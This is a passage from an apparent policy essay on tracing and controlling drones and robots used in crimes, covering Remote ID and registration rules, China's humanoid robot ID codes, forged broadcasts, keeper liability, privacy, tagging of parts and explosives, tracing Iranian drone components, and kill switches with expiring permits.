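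The rule does not create a central record of flights. In 2019 the FAA proposed that drones also report over the internet to private companies, which would keep the data for six months. It dropped the requirement after tens of thousands of public comments. Police investigating the drone over the Virginia farm needed a borrowed tower, but with those records they could have looked up earlier flights, at least those made while the pilot was obeying the rules.

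The rule also leaves out many small drones. An American who flies for fun does not have to register a drone or broadcast its identity if it weighs less than 250 grams, and manufacturers sell 249-gram drones with cameras good enough to look through a bedroom window.

Other governments have chosen different limits:

| Place | Who registers, in 2026 | Which drones broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Owners of drones of 250 g or more, and of lighter ones flown for work | Those that need registration, except at approved flying sites |
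| European Union | Operators of drones of 250 g or more, and of lighter ones with a camera unless they are toys | Most new models above the lightest class, and drones on higher-risk flights |
| Britain | Operators of drones of 250 g or more, or 100 g or more with a camera | Most new class-marked models since January 2026; older and home-built camera drones of 100 g or more from January 2028 |
| China | Owners of all civil drones, under their real names | Micro, light and small drones |

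Most state machines are outside the European rules, and military ones are outside the American rules as well.

For ordinary flights, European countries register the operator rather than the drone, so one person puts the same registration number on every drone they fly. A drone with Remote ID broadcasts that number along with its own serial number. The operator also receives three secret characters. Software can use these to check the number when someone enters it, because a person who copied the number from someone else's drone would not have them.

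China has the strictest registration rules. Under mandatory standards that took effect on 1 May 2026, a new drone should not fly until its owner has registered it under a real name and activated it. This makes it harder to buy a factory-built drone and ignore the register. But someone can still pay an acquaintance to register, build a drone from parts, or buy one that its first owner has already activated.

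### China's register of humanoids

On 22 May 2026 a standards committee backed by China's industry ministry launched a platform that gives humanoid robots identity codes, according to Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026). Each code has 29 characters, and Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) explains the layout:

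| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country |
| 3–6 | Company |
| 7–12 | Model |
| 13–29 | Serial number of the individual robot |

A robot receives its code on leaving the factory (TechNode's *China launches first humanoid robot lifecycle management platform in Beijing* (2026)). The Xinhua reporter 周 (2026) writes in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* that the code must stay the same for the robot's whole life, and that every humanoid sold or used in China needs an entry in the product information system. 周 also reports that a workshop replacing a key part must first get permission from whoever manages the robot, then relink the code to the machine and retest it. Without that rule, a workshop could put one robot's computer into another robot's body, and investigators would not know which robot's history to rely on.

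By June the platform had coded more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models, from more than 100 companies. According to a report cited in *Humanoid robots in China's Hubei to get life-cycle tracing ID numbers* (Chen and Liu, 2026), China had more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, which shipped 14,400 robots in 2025. The platform had coded nearly twice that many, which suggests wide coverage, but some manufacturers had probably not joined, and the number of robots without codes is unknown.

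The code has no field for an owner. According to Chen and Liu, the record behind it includes the manufacturer, hardware, factory filing, maintenance history and the kind of work the robot does. Anyone who scans the code with a phone sees the manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). The filing process may record a buyer, since the guidelines cover users as well as manufacturers and sellers (Jiang, in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*). But an owner's name does not appear in any account of the system, so it is best understood as a register of products.

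Guangming Daily mentions a humanoid robot in Macau that reportedly startled passers-by in March before police took it away. A code would have let police identify the manufacturer at once and ask who had bought the robot. If the buyer had since resold it for cash, police would have faced the same problem as in the garden case.

Recording only products makes more sense given the problem officials wanted to solve. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee, told Xinhua that after an accident it can be hard to tell whether the user made a mistake or the robot was defective. Investigators in such a case usually know who the user is but lack evidence about the machine. Chen and Liu report that the management platform can also show joint wear, battery status and accuracy in real time. If a robot regularly sends such data to a server, the connection records might help police identify its user,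 although nobody designed the code for that.

Reports disagree about how binding the system is. CGTN describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", and says manufacturers must recall robots with common defects and nobody may refurbish and resell scrapped ones. Guangming Daily notes that only group standards exist so far, which in China are standards that associations publish and companies normally adopt by choice. Mandatory standards were still in preparation in mid-2026, so a manufacturer that refused to take part probably risked losing business more than it risked a legal penalty.

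To change this, the ministry published draft rules in November that cover all kinds of robots, including industrial and service machines (IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026)). The consultation ran until 5 December. According to the Chinese finance portal 中财网's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), a manufacturer would have to mark every robot with a code before it left the factory, in at least three forms: stored data, text a person can read, and a mark a machine can scan. It would then have 20 working days to report the code to the platform. For robots already sold, it would report its own serial numbers.

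The draft also limits how many codes a manufacturer can request, normally to three times the previous year's output, and cancels any the manufacturer has not reported by 31 January of the following year. That should make it harder to stockpile genuine but unused codes, which would be valuable to anyone making untraceable robots. All these duties fall on the manufacturer, who could complete them before the robot has a buyer.

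A further consultation began on 2 December on mandatory standards that would cover tracing responsibility for humanoids (李 (2026), in *人形机器人需要全生命周期的严规管控*). The standards would also require data on scrapped robots to be irreversibly destroyed. This would protect privacy, since a care robot may have filmed a family for years, but someone who had used a robot to hurt a relative could scrap it and have the evidence lawfully destroyed. To prevent this, the standards could require a copy of the movement and command logs, but not the video, to be kept for a fixed period.

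### Who complies

In 2024 the FAA's register contained nearly 800,000 drones, but a register cannot show how many drones are missing from it. To measure compliance, researchers have to compare the drones picked up by a Remote ID receiver with those detected by radar, cameras or other sensors beside it, which can detect drones whether or not they broadcast. They also have to exclude drones that are legally exempt from broadcasting, which is difficult because exemption can depend on weight, and radar cannot measure a drone's weight precisely.

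The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined whether police could use the system. In 2019 it reported that officials from nine of the eleven law enforcement agencies it interviewed said their officers might not know how to respond to a drone incident or what to tell the FAA. In June 2024, three months after enforcement of Remote ID began, it found that the police agencies it interviewed still knew little about the system or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was developing an interface that would give them registration data but had no plan or timetable for releasing it. The lookup tool has since filled some of that gap.

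Few pilots have paid a penalty. In 2024 the FAA announced proposed fines totalling $341,413 against 27 people for breaking drone rules between October 2022 and June 2024, an average of about $12,600 each. The maximum is now $75,000 per violation. New York police log so many illegal flights each month that someone who breaks the rules without causing harm is probably very unlikely to be fined, even though many of those flights break only city rules.

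High compliance matters more than it may seem, because it determines what police can infer when a drone does not broadcast. Suppose that sensors over a city detect 10,000 flights, of which 10 are hostile. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the harmless flights broadcast, but only 2 of the hostile ones. The number of silent flights is then

0.05 × 9,990 + 8 ≈ 508,

and only 8 of these, or 1.6 per cent, are hostile. Police could not chase them all. If 99.9 per cent of the harmless flights broadcast, the number of silent flights falls to

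0.001 × 9,990 + 8 ≈ 18,

and 44 per cent of them are hostile. Exempt drones do as much damage here as disobedient ones, because lightweight camera drones and police drones without a broadcast also add to the silent traffic. This is an argument for Britain's lower weight limit. It is also an argument for letting air traffic controllers and police know privately where exempt state drones are flying.

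So Suarez's map could work over an airport or a parliament, where authorities can afford sensors and forbid most flights. Nobody monitors an ordinary suburb for drones that aren't broadcasting, so a stalker there loses very little by turning the broadcast off.

### False identities

An attacker may broadcast false identification because a drone that broadcasts nothing would stand out. Neither the American nor the European rules require a drone to prove that its message is genuine, and researchers have shown that cheap radio equipment can produce false messages. A real drone could use somebody else's number, or a transmitter could report a drone that does not exist. The attacker might do this to frame a neighbour or to keep the police busy elsewhere.

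Digital signatures would make such messages much harder to forge. The drone holds a secret number, called a private key, in a protected chip and uses it to sign its messages. A receiver checks the signatures with a matching public key, which cannot create them. When the owner registers the drone, the authority certifies that this public key belongs to a registered drone. If anyone changes even one digit of the drone's number or position in a signed message, the check fails.

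One practical difficulty is that a common kind of signature takes up 64 bytes and the basic Remote ID message holds only 25. The drone therefore has to spread each signature over several messages and sign less often. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a method for doing this, but regulators would still have to require it.

A signature shows which key signed a message, but not whether the message is true. If someone sends fake signals to the drone's satellite receiver, the drone will sign a false position. An attacker might also record a signed message and replay it later, although its time and position would then be wrong. The drone's owner, who has unlimited physical access to it, may be able to extract the key. Police can detect some of these tricks by measuring the direction of the radio signal and comparing it with the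 position in the message.

Printed codes are easier to copy. Someone could photograph the code on a robot in a shopping centre and print it on another of the same model, as car thieves do with number plates. The Chinese draft would help because it requires the stored and printed codes to match, but police would discover a mismatch only after seizing the robot. Until then, a victim or witness would have only the printed code, and clothing could cover that. A humanoid needs to broadcast its identity by radio, as a drone does, if witnesses are to identify it while it is attacking someone.

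### When the registered keeper was not the user

Even if the broadcast is genuine and the register is up to date, a match shows only who registered the drone. It is good evidence that the registered keeper flew it if he lives alone and the drone took off from his garden an hour after he threatened the victim, but poor evidence if the drone belongs to a school with forty pupils. Police therefore have to find out who had the drone at the time, and the keeper is the obvious person to ask.

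A keeper who used the machine in an attack himself has good reason to claim it was stolen. A theft report made a month before the attack is fairly convincing, unlike one made the morning after. Owners could report thefts through an app that records the time, which would protect honest people and make false claims harder. An attacker could still report a false theft in advance, but he would have to avoid flying the machine near his home, and an insurance claim would add fraud to the charges.

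Hijacking is harder to prove or disprove, because the machine may have been in the keeper's garage both before and after the attack. Investigators would look for an unfamiliar controller in its connection records, commands from an unknown address, or the same intrusion in other robots of that model. An intruder who deletes the logs leaves an innocent keeper with no record of the intrusion. Storing a copy of the connection records with the manufacturer would protect keepers against this, but it would reduce their privacy.

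If the register is out of date, a drone that its owner threw away two years ago may still be traced to him, and he may not remember who took it. Britain deals with this problem for cars by holding the registered keeper answerable until he tells the licensing authority about a sale. A similar rule would have given the student in the garden case a reason to ask the buyer's name and report it. The buyer might have given a false name, so the rule would also have to require him to confirm his own identity. When a robot is scrapped in China, Xinhua reports, recyclers should remove all its links before taking it apart. If they removed the links and then sold the robot instead, it would still work but have no owner on record, which is a good reason for the ban on reselling scrapped robots.

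Whether a keeper should answer for a machine depends on whether that means telling police who had it or being held guilty of what that person did with it. Telling police is a small burden, and British motorists already have this duty. A registered keeper who fails to name the driver when police ask can be fined up to £1,000 and given six penalty points, but does not become guilty of the driver's offence. Two motorists complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the duty forced them to incriminate themselves, but the court ruled against them in 2007.

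Making keepers pay for the damage is harsher but defensible. Under Germany's aviation act, which treats drones as aircraft, the keeper generally has to compensate people injured in an accident even if he was not at fault. If somebody uses the aircraft without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead, but the keeper remains liable too if his own fault made the use possible. By the same rule, the keeper of an armed security robot should expect to pay if he left it in an unlocked shed, but not if someone broke into a locked one to take it.

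The German rule also gives sensible results for many hijackings. A keeper who ignored a security update for a year has made the intrusion easier. But if the manufacturer shipped 10,000 robots with the same flaw and no update, it would be unjust to make the keepers pay for something they could not have prevented. The manufacturer should pay, and it is also the only party able to prevent the next attack.

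Convicting a keeper of somebody else's crime would be wrong and probably useless. It would encourage owners to lock up their robots, but liability for damages does that too. It would also let an attacker injure someone with an enemy's stolen drone and send the enemy to prison for it. Police arrested a couple over Gatwick, which shows how easily people can come under suspicion just for owning the right equipment.

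Victims may need money even if nobody finds the culprit. British motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates people injured by untraced drivers, and a similar levy on robot insurance would do much of what the European Parliament wanted from its fund. Jones mentions a much older remedy, the deodand, under which the authorities seized an object or animal that had caused harm and sold it to pay compensation. That could work for an expensive humanoid with no known owner, but selling a used attack drone would raise almost nothing.

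### Privacy

Pilots' most immediate complaint is that the American broadcast shows strangers where they are standing. Somebody angry about a drone can walk up to the pilot, and a thief can find a person alone in a field with expensive equipment. If the drone always uses the same number, anyone with receivers around a town can work out where its pilot lives and how the pilot spends the weekend. A government could track journalists who film its police in the same way. Registers also leak, and burglars could use a list of people who own expensive machines.

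Tyler Brennan, a drone user, and the shop he owned argued in court that Remote ID amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant, in breach of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. In July 2022 a federal appeals court rejected this in *Brennan v. Dickson*. It held that drone pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of their drone systems during flight, since people normally fly in the open, where others can see them. The broadcast is also local, stops when the flight ends, and does not contain a name.

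Brennan had challenged the rule as a whole, so it was not enough to show that officials might abuse it. The judges left room for a later case about how the government actually used the data, for example if it stored the broadcasts and tracked someone for months. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records. Suarez thought robots should have no privacy in public, but a robot's movements often reveal where its owner has been. His app, with its public history of every machine's movements, would therefore be harder to defend than the rule the court approved.

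Better designs could meet part of the objection. A session ID gives the drone a different number for each flight, which the FAA can connect to the serial number but a neighbour cannot. In 2021, Pietro Tedeschi, Savio Sciancalepore and Roberto Di Pietro went further with a system called ARID. The drone encrypts its permanent identity together with fresh random data and broadcasts the result as a temporary name that only a trusted authority can decrypt. Each new name looks unrelated to the last, and each message carries proof that it comes from a registered drone. When police bring a message to the authority, it decrypts the name to identify the drone, so it does not have to store a list of temporary names. On a real drone, the most demanding version took about 11 milliseconds to produce a message.

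ARID hides pilots' identities from their neighbours but not from the authority, which can identify every pilot whose messages it receives. That is a serious weakness in a country whose government wants to know who filmed a demonstration. Existing cryptographic methods could split the decryption key between several holders, so that a regulator could learn a pilot's name only with a court's help. This would restrain the government only if the court were independent.

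Hiding the pilot's name also leaves the pilot's position public, because the American rule requires drones to broadcast it unencrypted. A regulator could require the position to be encrypted too, so that only the police could read it. Pilots would then be safer from thieves and angry strangers. But a woman who found a drone at her window could no longer see on her phone where its pilot was, and would have to wait for an officer who had the key and knew how to use it.

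## Tagging parts, materials and software

Tagging means putting marks in parts, materials or software so that investigators can trace a machine, or pieces of it. The marks are meant to help when, for example, a drone crashes with its broadcast off and no number on its casing. In *The Coming Robot Crime Wave* (2010), Sharkey, Goodman and Ross proposed that engineers build "telltale clues" into software and components, and that police set up databases for matching and tracing robot crimes, "just as they do guns and ammunition". They did not describe how the clues or the databases would work.

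Governments have decades of experience with marks on guns and explosives, which gives some idea of what marks on robots could achieve. Investigators trace a gun to a buyer by following its serial number through sales records. Matching is a separate task, in which a laboratory compares the scratches on cartridge cases from two shootings and may conclude that the same gun fired both, even if nobody knows whose it was.

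### Serial numbers on guns

The American system for tracing guns dates from 1968. After a series of assassinations, Congress required manufacturers and importers to put serial numbers on guns, and required dealers to get licences and record their sales, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). When police recover a gun, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) uses these records to look for the first person who bought it from a dealer.

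ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* shows how well this works. Police asked for traces of 515,121 guns that they had recovered in 2023, and ATF identified a buyer for 80 per cent of them. But of the guns it traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023, only 13 per cent had turned up with that buyer. Somebody else had the gun in 56 per cent of cases, and in the other 31 per cent ATF had no record of who had it. Overall, a trace led to the person who had the gun about

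0.80 × 0.13 ≈ 10 per cent

of the time, and even that person may not have fired it.

A trace that leads to the wrong person can still help. Guns sold in 2022 made up 6.7 per cent of all guns sold in the 20 years to 2022, but 22 per cent of the guns from that period that police recovered and ATF traced in 2023. Thieves would take old and new guns roughly in proportion to their numbers, so ATF infers that many crime guns come from people who buy them from dealers and soon pass them on. Police can question these buyers and look for names that recur. This is useful against someone who supplies a gang, but a man who buys a single drone to attack his neighbour would not show up as a repeat buyer.

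Sales records also have to survive after a dealer closes. Licensed gun dealers who go out of business must send their records to ATF, and 46 per cent of traces in 2022 and 2023 depended on those records. No such archive exists for shops that sell drone parts, and many of those shops will probably close too.

The system does not work for "ghost guns", which people make privately, often from kits, without serial numbers. The US Justice Department reports that police recovered 1,629 suspected ghost guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, the latter equal to about 5 per cent of the number of guns that police asked ATF to trace that year. Some of the rise may reflect better reporting. Investigators linked nearly 1,700 homicides to these guns from 2017 to 2023.

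Before 2022, companies sold components for home-built "ghost guns" without serial numbers or background checks because the parts were not finished enough to count as firearms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*. A 2022 rule extended the legal definition of a firearm to some kits, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. The rule could work because American law already required a serial number on one part of every commercial gun, the frame or receiver. The law does not single out any part of a drone in this way, so a home-built drone is in much the same position as a ghost gun was before the rule.

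Drones have one advantage for investigators. A drone that crashes or explodes stays near the victim, whereas a gunman usually takes his gun away.

### Particles in explosives

The most widely adopted rule on marking explosives helps with detecting them but not with tracing them. By 2023, 156 states had joined the 1991 *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection*. The *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the Convention*, a guide from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, explains that each state must prevent the manufacture of plastic explosives without one of four detection agents. These chemicals help security staff find a bomb before it goes off, but they do not identify a buyer because many batches contain the same agent.

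Since 1980, following years of terrorist attacks, Switzerland has required manufacturers to mix coded particles into most commercial blasting explosives. *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), a US National Research Council report whose committee sent members to the Swiss laboratory, describes one design as a plastic chip about a millimetre across, with nine coloured layers whose order forms a code. After a bombing, technicians collect debris from around the crater and use a microscope to read the code on any chips they find. They then ask the manufacturer where it sold the explosive.

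The Swiss at first wanted a separate code for each type of explosive, but factories often ended up with two codes in one product. After two years officials settled for a code that identifies only the manufacturer and the production period, which covers up to six months or 150 to 300 tonnes of output. Even 150 tonnes makes 600,000 sticks of 250 grams. Shops had to keep buyers' names for five years, but the sales slip did not include the code, so a chip could lead only to a list of possible buyers.

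The National Research Council reports that between 1984 and 1994 the Swiss solved 28 of the 63 cases in which they found particles (44 per cent) and 31 of the 191 in which they did not (16 per cent). The same table gives a total of 54 solved cases, although these figures add up to 59. If all five extra cases were among those with particles, the rate for that group would still be 37 per cent.

Something other than the particles may explain this difference. Someone who uses commercial dynamite has often stolen it or holds a licence, which gives police a lead even without particles, while many of the untagged bombs contained fireworks or gunpowder. Technicians are also more likely to find particles in well-preserved debris, which may contain other evidence. The same reforms required buyers to pass an examination and store explosives securely, and cut the number of shops from at least 200 to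 fewer than 50. These measures may have prevented more bombings than the particles did.

The Swiss accepted that tagging particles would not have stopped earlier attacks on Switzerland by foreign terrorists, because those groups used explosives made in the countries that sponsored them. British officials saw little value in tagging because they already knew that the Irish Republican Army was responsible for most bombings, and it could get fertiliser for its bombs from many sympathetic farmers. Both objections apply to drone attacks by states. Tagging would have helped in the Leipzig case only if the country that made the explosives had tagged them and shared its sales records.

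In the late 1970s American manufacturers produced more than 6 million pounds of tagged explosives in a trial. Particles were part of the evidence that convicted a bomber named McFillen, though lawyers and officials still disputed their importance in 1998. The committee nevertheless recommended against compulsory tagging at that time, mainly because of the cost. The particles cost $326 a pound and made up 0.05 per cent of the explosive by weight, which comes to

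326 × 0.0005 = $0.163 per pound of explosive.

This would have added 11 per cent to the price of good dynamite but more than doubled the price of the cheap mixture of fertiliser and fuel oil that quarries use. Tagging all the explosives the United States produced, 5 billion pounds in 1995, would have cost about $815 million a year before any discount. The particles could also mislead investigators. If a quarry blasted gypsum with tagged explosive, particles might end up in plasterboard and later in the rubble of a bombed house.

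The committee suggested tagging detonators and boosters if the threat grew. Bombers need them to set off the fertiliser mixture, and tagging them would be cheaper because far fewer are made. The committee thought that well-publicised tags might deter some bombers but knew of no evidence that they did. A companion National Academies report on gunpowder set a stricter test, requiring that tags lead to faster arrests and more certain convictions.

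Switzerland apparently still requires a marking substance in explosives. The federal police register of explosives, fedpol's *Répertoire des matières explosives* (2026), describes the substance as unnecessary in products that crews pump straight into boreholes, which implies that other products need it.

### Tracing military drones through their parts

On 13 September 2022, Ukrainian forces recovered a drone near Kupiansk marked with the Russian name "Geran-2". CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* explains that the drone had come from Iran. That November, Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined wreckage from three drone models and concluded that all were Iranian-made, according to FlightGlobal.

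The organisation's investigators photograph parts, record their markings in a database and ask manufacturers who bought them. The buyer is usually a distributor, who may be able to name the next company in the chain. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report written with the organisation, states that by April 2025 the investigators had sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests about parts from drones and missiles found in Ukraine. In 20 Shahed-136-type drones, they identified the brand of more than 1,400 parts, and all but 15 of these came from companies based outside Russia and Iran.

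Parts can show when a drone was made. In November 2022 Iran said it had supplied drones to Russia only before the invasion. But in April 2023 investigators examined an Iranian Shahed containing a power converter made between 9 and 15 January 2023, so Iran's account could not be true of that drone.

Parts can also connect attacks in different wars. In 2023 investigators found a Japanese component in a Shahed drone in Ukraine. UN experts had seen the same model in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer's records showed that the parts came from one production batch, which it had sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017, supposedly for an electronics firm in China. This is good evidence of a shared supply network, but it does not show who launched any of the drones.

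Tracing normally ends with a supplier. Strider (2026), a commercial intelligence firm, describes a South Korean servomotor from a Houthi drone that investigators traced to a toy shop in Tehran. The shop sold remote-controlled aircraft, so stocking the motor was not suspicious. Hayes reports that most of the middlemen have no direct connection with the Russian, Iranian or North Korean governments and are trying to make money. There is no evidence that the original manufacturers knew before a sale that their parts would be used in these weapons.

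Identifying a middleman may help governments stop the supply more than identifying a drone pilot would. Conflict Armament Research traced hundreds of supply chains to a handful of large distributors. In July 2023 it also reported that an Iranian company, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan, made parts for the drones and was not on American, European or UN sanctions lists. Investigators can find such companies without tracing every drone, which would be impossible. NAKO, a Ukrainian watchdog, counted more than 5,000 Shaheds used by Russia against Ukraine in December 2025 alone.

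Identifying the suppliers has not stopped the supply of parts. A Ukrainian forensic analysis described by UNITED24 Media found newly made components from the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, Taiwan and China in a Geran-2 drone from 2026. Chinese parts had replaced only some of the simpler Western ones found in a drone from February 2025.

A private killer is harder to identify by tracing parts. In Ukraine, investigators know which army launched the drones and want to find out how it got the parts. Police investigating a murder need to find out who used the machine. They may be able to trace its parts to a manufacturer, distributor and shop, but these companies probably had nothing to do with the crime.

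### Which robot parts to mark

The American committee's advice about detonators suggests marking parts that a robot cannot do without and that few people buy for other reasons. Few parts meet both conditions:

| Part | What could identify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Processor or autopilot | A unique number that many chips already contain | Shops rarely record which buyer received which number |
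| Radio or mobile modem | A hardware number, which a phone network can log | An autonomous machine may not need a radio |
| Motor | A batch or serial number on metal that may survive a blast | Toys and models use the same motors |
| Battery | A number on the pack or its cells | Owners replace batteries often, and fire can destroy labels |

The autopilot is probably the best part of a drone to tag. Every drone that keeps itself stable needs one, and fewer people buy autopilots than motors or batteries. More powerful computers, such as the Nvidia computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, would be worth tagging too, although students and factories also buy them. If a pilot steers the drone over the phone network, its modem number could also show where it had connected before.

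Humanoid factories have shown that detailed marking is practical. At a production line that opened in Beijing in January 2026, each robot has more than 1,000 parts, and every part has its own "ID card" so that it can be tracked through production, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026). If the manufacturer keeps the records, investigators with only an arm or a joint could identify the robot it came from. They would still need a sales record to find the owner.

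Secondhand parts can mislead investigators. ATF notes that some American police forces destroy the frame of a seized gun but sell its other parts, some of which carry the old serial number and may end up in a ghost gun. Similarly, a home-built drone could contain an autopilot from a drone that a hobbyist crashed and sold for spares. The autopilot's serial number would then lead police to the hobbyist, much as the garden drone's number led them to the student.

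### What sellers would have to record

A mark can lead to a person only if the shop checks the buyer's identity and records it with the part's number and the date. Online marketplaces would have to do the same, or buyers could avoid the check by ordering from abroad. Shops that closed would have to send their records to an archive, as American gun dealers do. Five years is probably too short to keep the records. The Swiss laboratory kept its own records for 15 years and wanted manufacturers and sellers to do the same.

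Parts can be hard to trace once they are sold. A European manufacturer whose relay turned up in a North Korean missile told investigators that it made the parts in large numbers without serial numbers, sold them through several distributors for many civilian uses, and could not follow later sales, including those online. Hayes's report recommends making distributors more accountable, which would at least put the duty on companies that deal with the next buyer.

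Even without serial numbers, records of batches could narrow a search. Suppose that a country has 200,000 drone hobbyists, and that police recover a drone with parts from three batches. The autopilot's batch went to 5,000 of these people, the motors' batch to 8,000 and the battery's batch to 4,000. If the purchases were independent, the number of people who had bought from all three by chance would be about

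200,000 × (5,000 / 200,000) × (8,000 / 200,000) × (4,000 / 200,000) = 4.

Police could easily interview four people. The real list would be longer, because purchases are not independent: people often buy everything from one shop on the same day. It would also miss the attacker if he had bought even one of the parts secondhand. But the example shows why sales records could be more useful than expensive marks.

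Such a rule would create a record, going back years, of what every hobbyist had bought, which raises the same privacy concerns as a drone register. A narrower rule could cover only autopilots and the more powerful computers, and let police search the records only after a serious crime. That seems proportionate for murder, but it would do little about harassment, because most stalkers use a ready-made camera drone that the manufacturer has already numbered.

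Open designs limit any such rule, because someone can print a frame at home and small workshops can copy a published circuit board. Printed parts may still carry tiny accidental flaws from the printer that made them. In 2018 researchers at the University at Buffalo used such flaws to match printed plastic keys to the right machine among 14 printers with 99.8 per cent accuracy. This method could help confirm that a suspect's printer made a drone's frame, but police would have to find the printer first.

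### Clues in software

A manufacturer could put a different hidden number in each copy of its software and link it to the account that downloaded the copy. If enough of the memory survived a crash, investigators could read the number and ask the manufacturer whose account it was. This would cost far less than marking metal or plastic, and if a later owner had to open a new account, the manufacturer could update the record.

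Open-source autopilot software is an obvious gap in any tagging scheme, because anyone can download it without an account and compile their own version. However, people who write or alter code often leave traces of their habits in it, such as the names they choose or a mistake they repeat. A laboratory that found the same unusual mistake in the software of two drones would have reason to suspect a common author. The match would be much weaker evidence if somebody had published the code, since others could have copied it.

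Sharkey and his co-authors worried that a universal operating system for robots would expose every robot to the same attack. Such a system would let engineers add a telltale clue once and have it appear in every robot. But the rest of the shared code would also be the same everywhere, so forensic investigators would learn less from it about who had prepared a particular machine.

The strongest software record is one kept outside the robot, such as the connection records on a manufacturer's server. A robot that has to contact the server before it will run leaves a record there that survives even if the robot burns. A robot built from open designs would not make that contact.

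## Kill switches, built-in limits and bans

If a manufacturer's robots have to contact its server before they run, the manufacturer can refuse the request as well as record it, and a refused robot will not start. Many people who worry about dangerous robots would rather have this power than a better register, because a machine can be stopped without knowing who sent it, while tracing begins only after the harm and may lead to a student who sold her drone for cash.

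A kill switch lets someone other than the user stop a machine remotely. Engineers also build in limits that work without a command, such as software that keeps drones away from airports. Some campaigners and legislators want to ban certain machines altogether.

### Who can use the switch

People also use the name "kill switch" for the stop button on a controller or on the robot itself. How much any switch helps against a deliberate attack depends on who can use it:

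| Who can use it | Typical form | Value against a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| User | Button on the controller | None if the user is the attacker |
| Bystanders | Button on the robot's body | Works only within reach, and the attacker can remove it |
| Manufacturer | Command over the internet | Works if the robot is online and unmodified |
| Police | Radio command, or a request to the manufacturer | The same, and police must first identify the machine |

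A remote switch that any bystander could use would let a woman ground her stalker's drone from her phone. It would also let anyone ground a drone carrying blood to a hospital, and let a burglar turn off a security robot before climbing the fence.

Manufacturers and dealers already use kill switches against thieves. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and harvesters from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine. CNN reported that some of the machines reached Chechnya, where the thieves found them remotely locked by the dealer. There is better evidence from phones that locks deter theft. Officials said iPhone thefts fell by 25 per cent in New York and 40 per cent in San Francisco in the year after Apple introduced a remote lock in 2013. Other things may have contributed, but a thief has little reason to steal a phone that nobody can use. A similar lock would make it harder to use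 a stolen robot in an attack, which is one way its registered keeper can come under false suspicion.

To shut down a single machine remotely, police must be able to identify it. They would have needed the number of the drone over the Virginia farm to ground it without grounding every drone of that model in the county. A kill switch therefore works best on machines that already transmit an identifier, which are also the easiest to trace.

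### What happens when contact is lost

Designers have to decide what a machine does when it loses its link to the person controlling it. DJI (2025) says it was the first company to make drones fly home by themselves when this happens. Returning home improves safety and may also lead police to the launch point. But pilots can usually choose a different setting, and an attacker who builds his own drone can make it continue to the victim.

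Stopping a robot at once is not always safe. A drone that cuts its motors over a crowd falls on the crowd. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that a walking humanoid stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance. If someone cuts the power, it falls, which may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the shutdown. A humanoid needs a stop that first brings it to a stable position, such as kneeling, and this takes time and working software.

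A remote kill switch cannot stop a machine that does not receive signals. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could have sent it a command to stop. Armies build such drones to resist jamming, and a private attacker can get the same protection by unplugging the receiver.

### Permits that expire

An expiring permit would make a robot eventually stop if it lost its connection. The permit is a short message, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, that allows the robot to run until a stated time. A protected chip checks the signature and the time, and disables the motors when the permit expires. The robot's software sends a renewal request whenever it is online. The issuer can stop a stolen robot by declining to renew its permit, and the thief cannot prevent this by removing the antenna.

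It is hard to choose how long a permit should last. If permits last 24 hours and robots renew them every hour, a robot will keep running for 23 to 24 hours after the issuer stops renewing its permit, while a drone attack may take ten minutes. If permits lasted five minutes and robots renewed them every minute, the issuer could stop a robot within five minutes. But any robot that spent five minutes in a cellar without a signal would stop too, and so would every robot in the country if the server failed for that long. With 24-hour permits, the server could be down for 23 hours before any connected robot stopped.

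Long permits are therefore no use against a single strike, but they could help end a campaign of harassment. Once the family on the Virginia farm had the drone's number, a judge could have ordered the issuer to stop renewing the drone's permit. The flights would have ended within a day, though the police might still not have known who the pilot was.

Permits would have other drawbacks. The issuer would learn from each renewal that a robot is running and perhaps where, and would end up with the central record of movements that American regulators decided against for drones. Farmers with poor internet connections would have to take their machines somewhere with a signal. Robots could also stop working if their manufacturer went bankrupt. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that its $799 children's robot, Moxie, would stop working because it depended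 on the company's servers. Embodied later released software that let owners run the robot without them. A law that required permits would have to provide for someone to take over a failed manufacturer's server.

None of this affects a machine built from open designs, since its builder will leave out the chip. The owner of a factory-made drone may also be able to replace its autopilot with one that needs no permit. Permits would mostly restrain people who misuse ready-made machines, as most known harassers have done.

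### Stop buttons for humanoids

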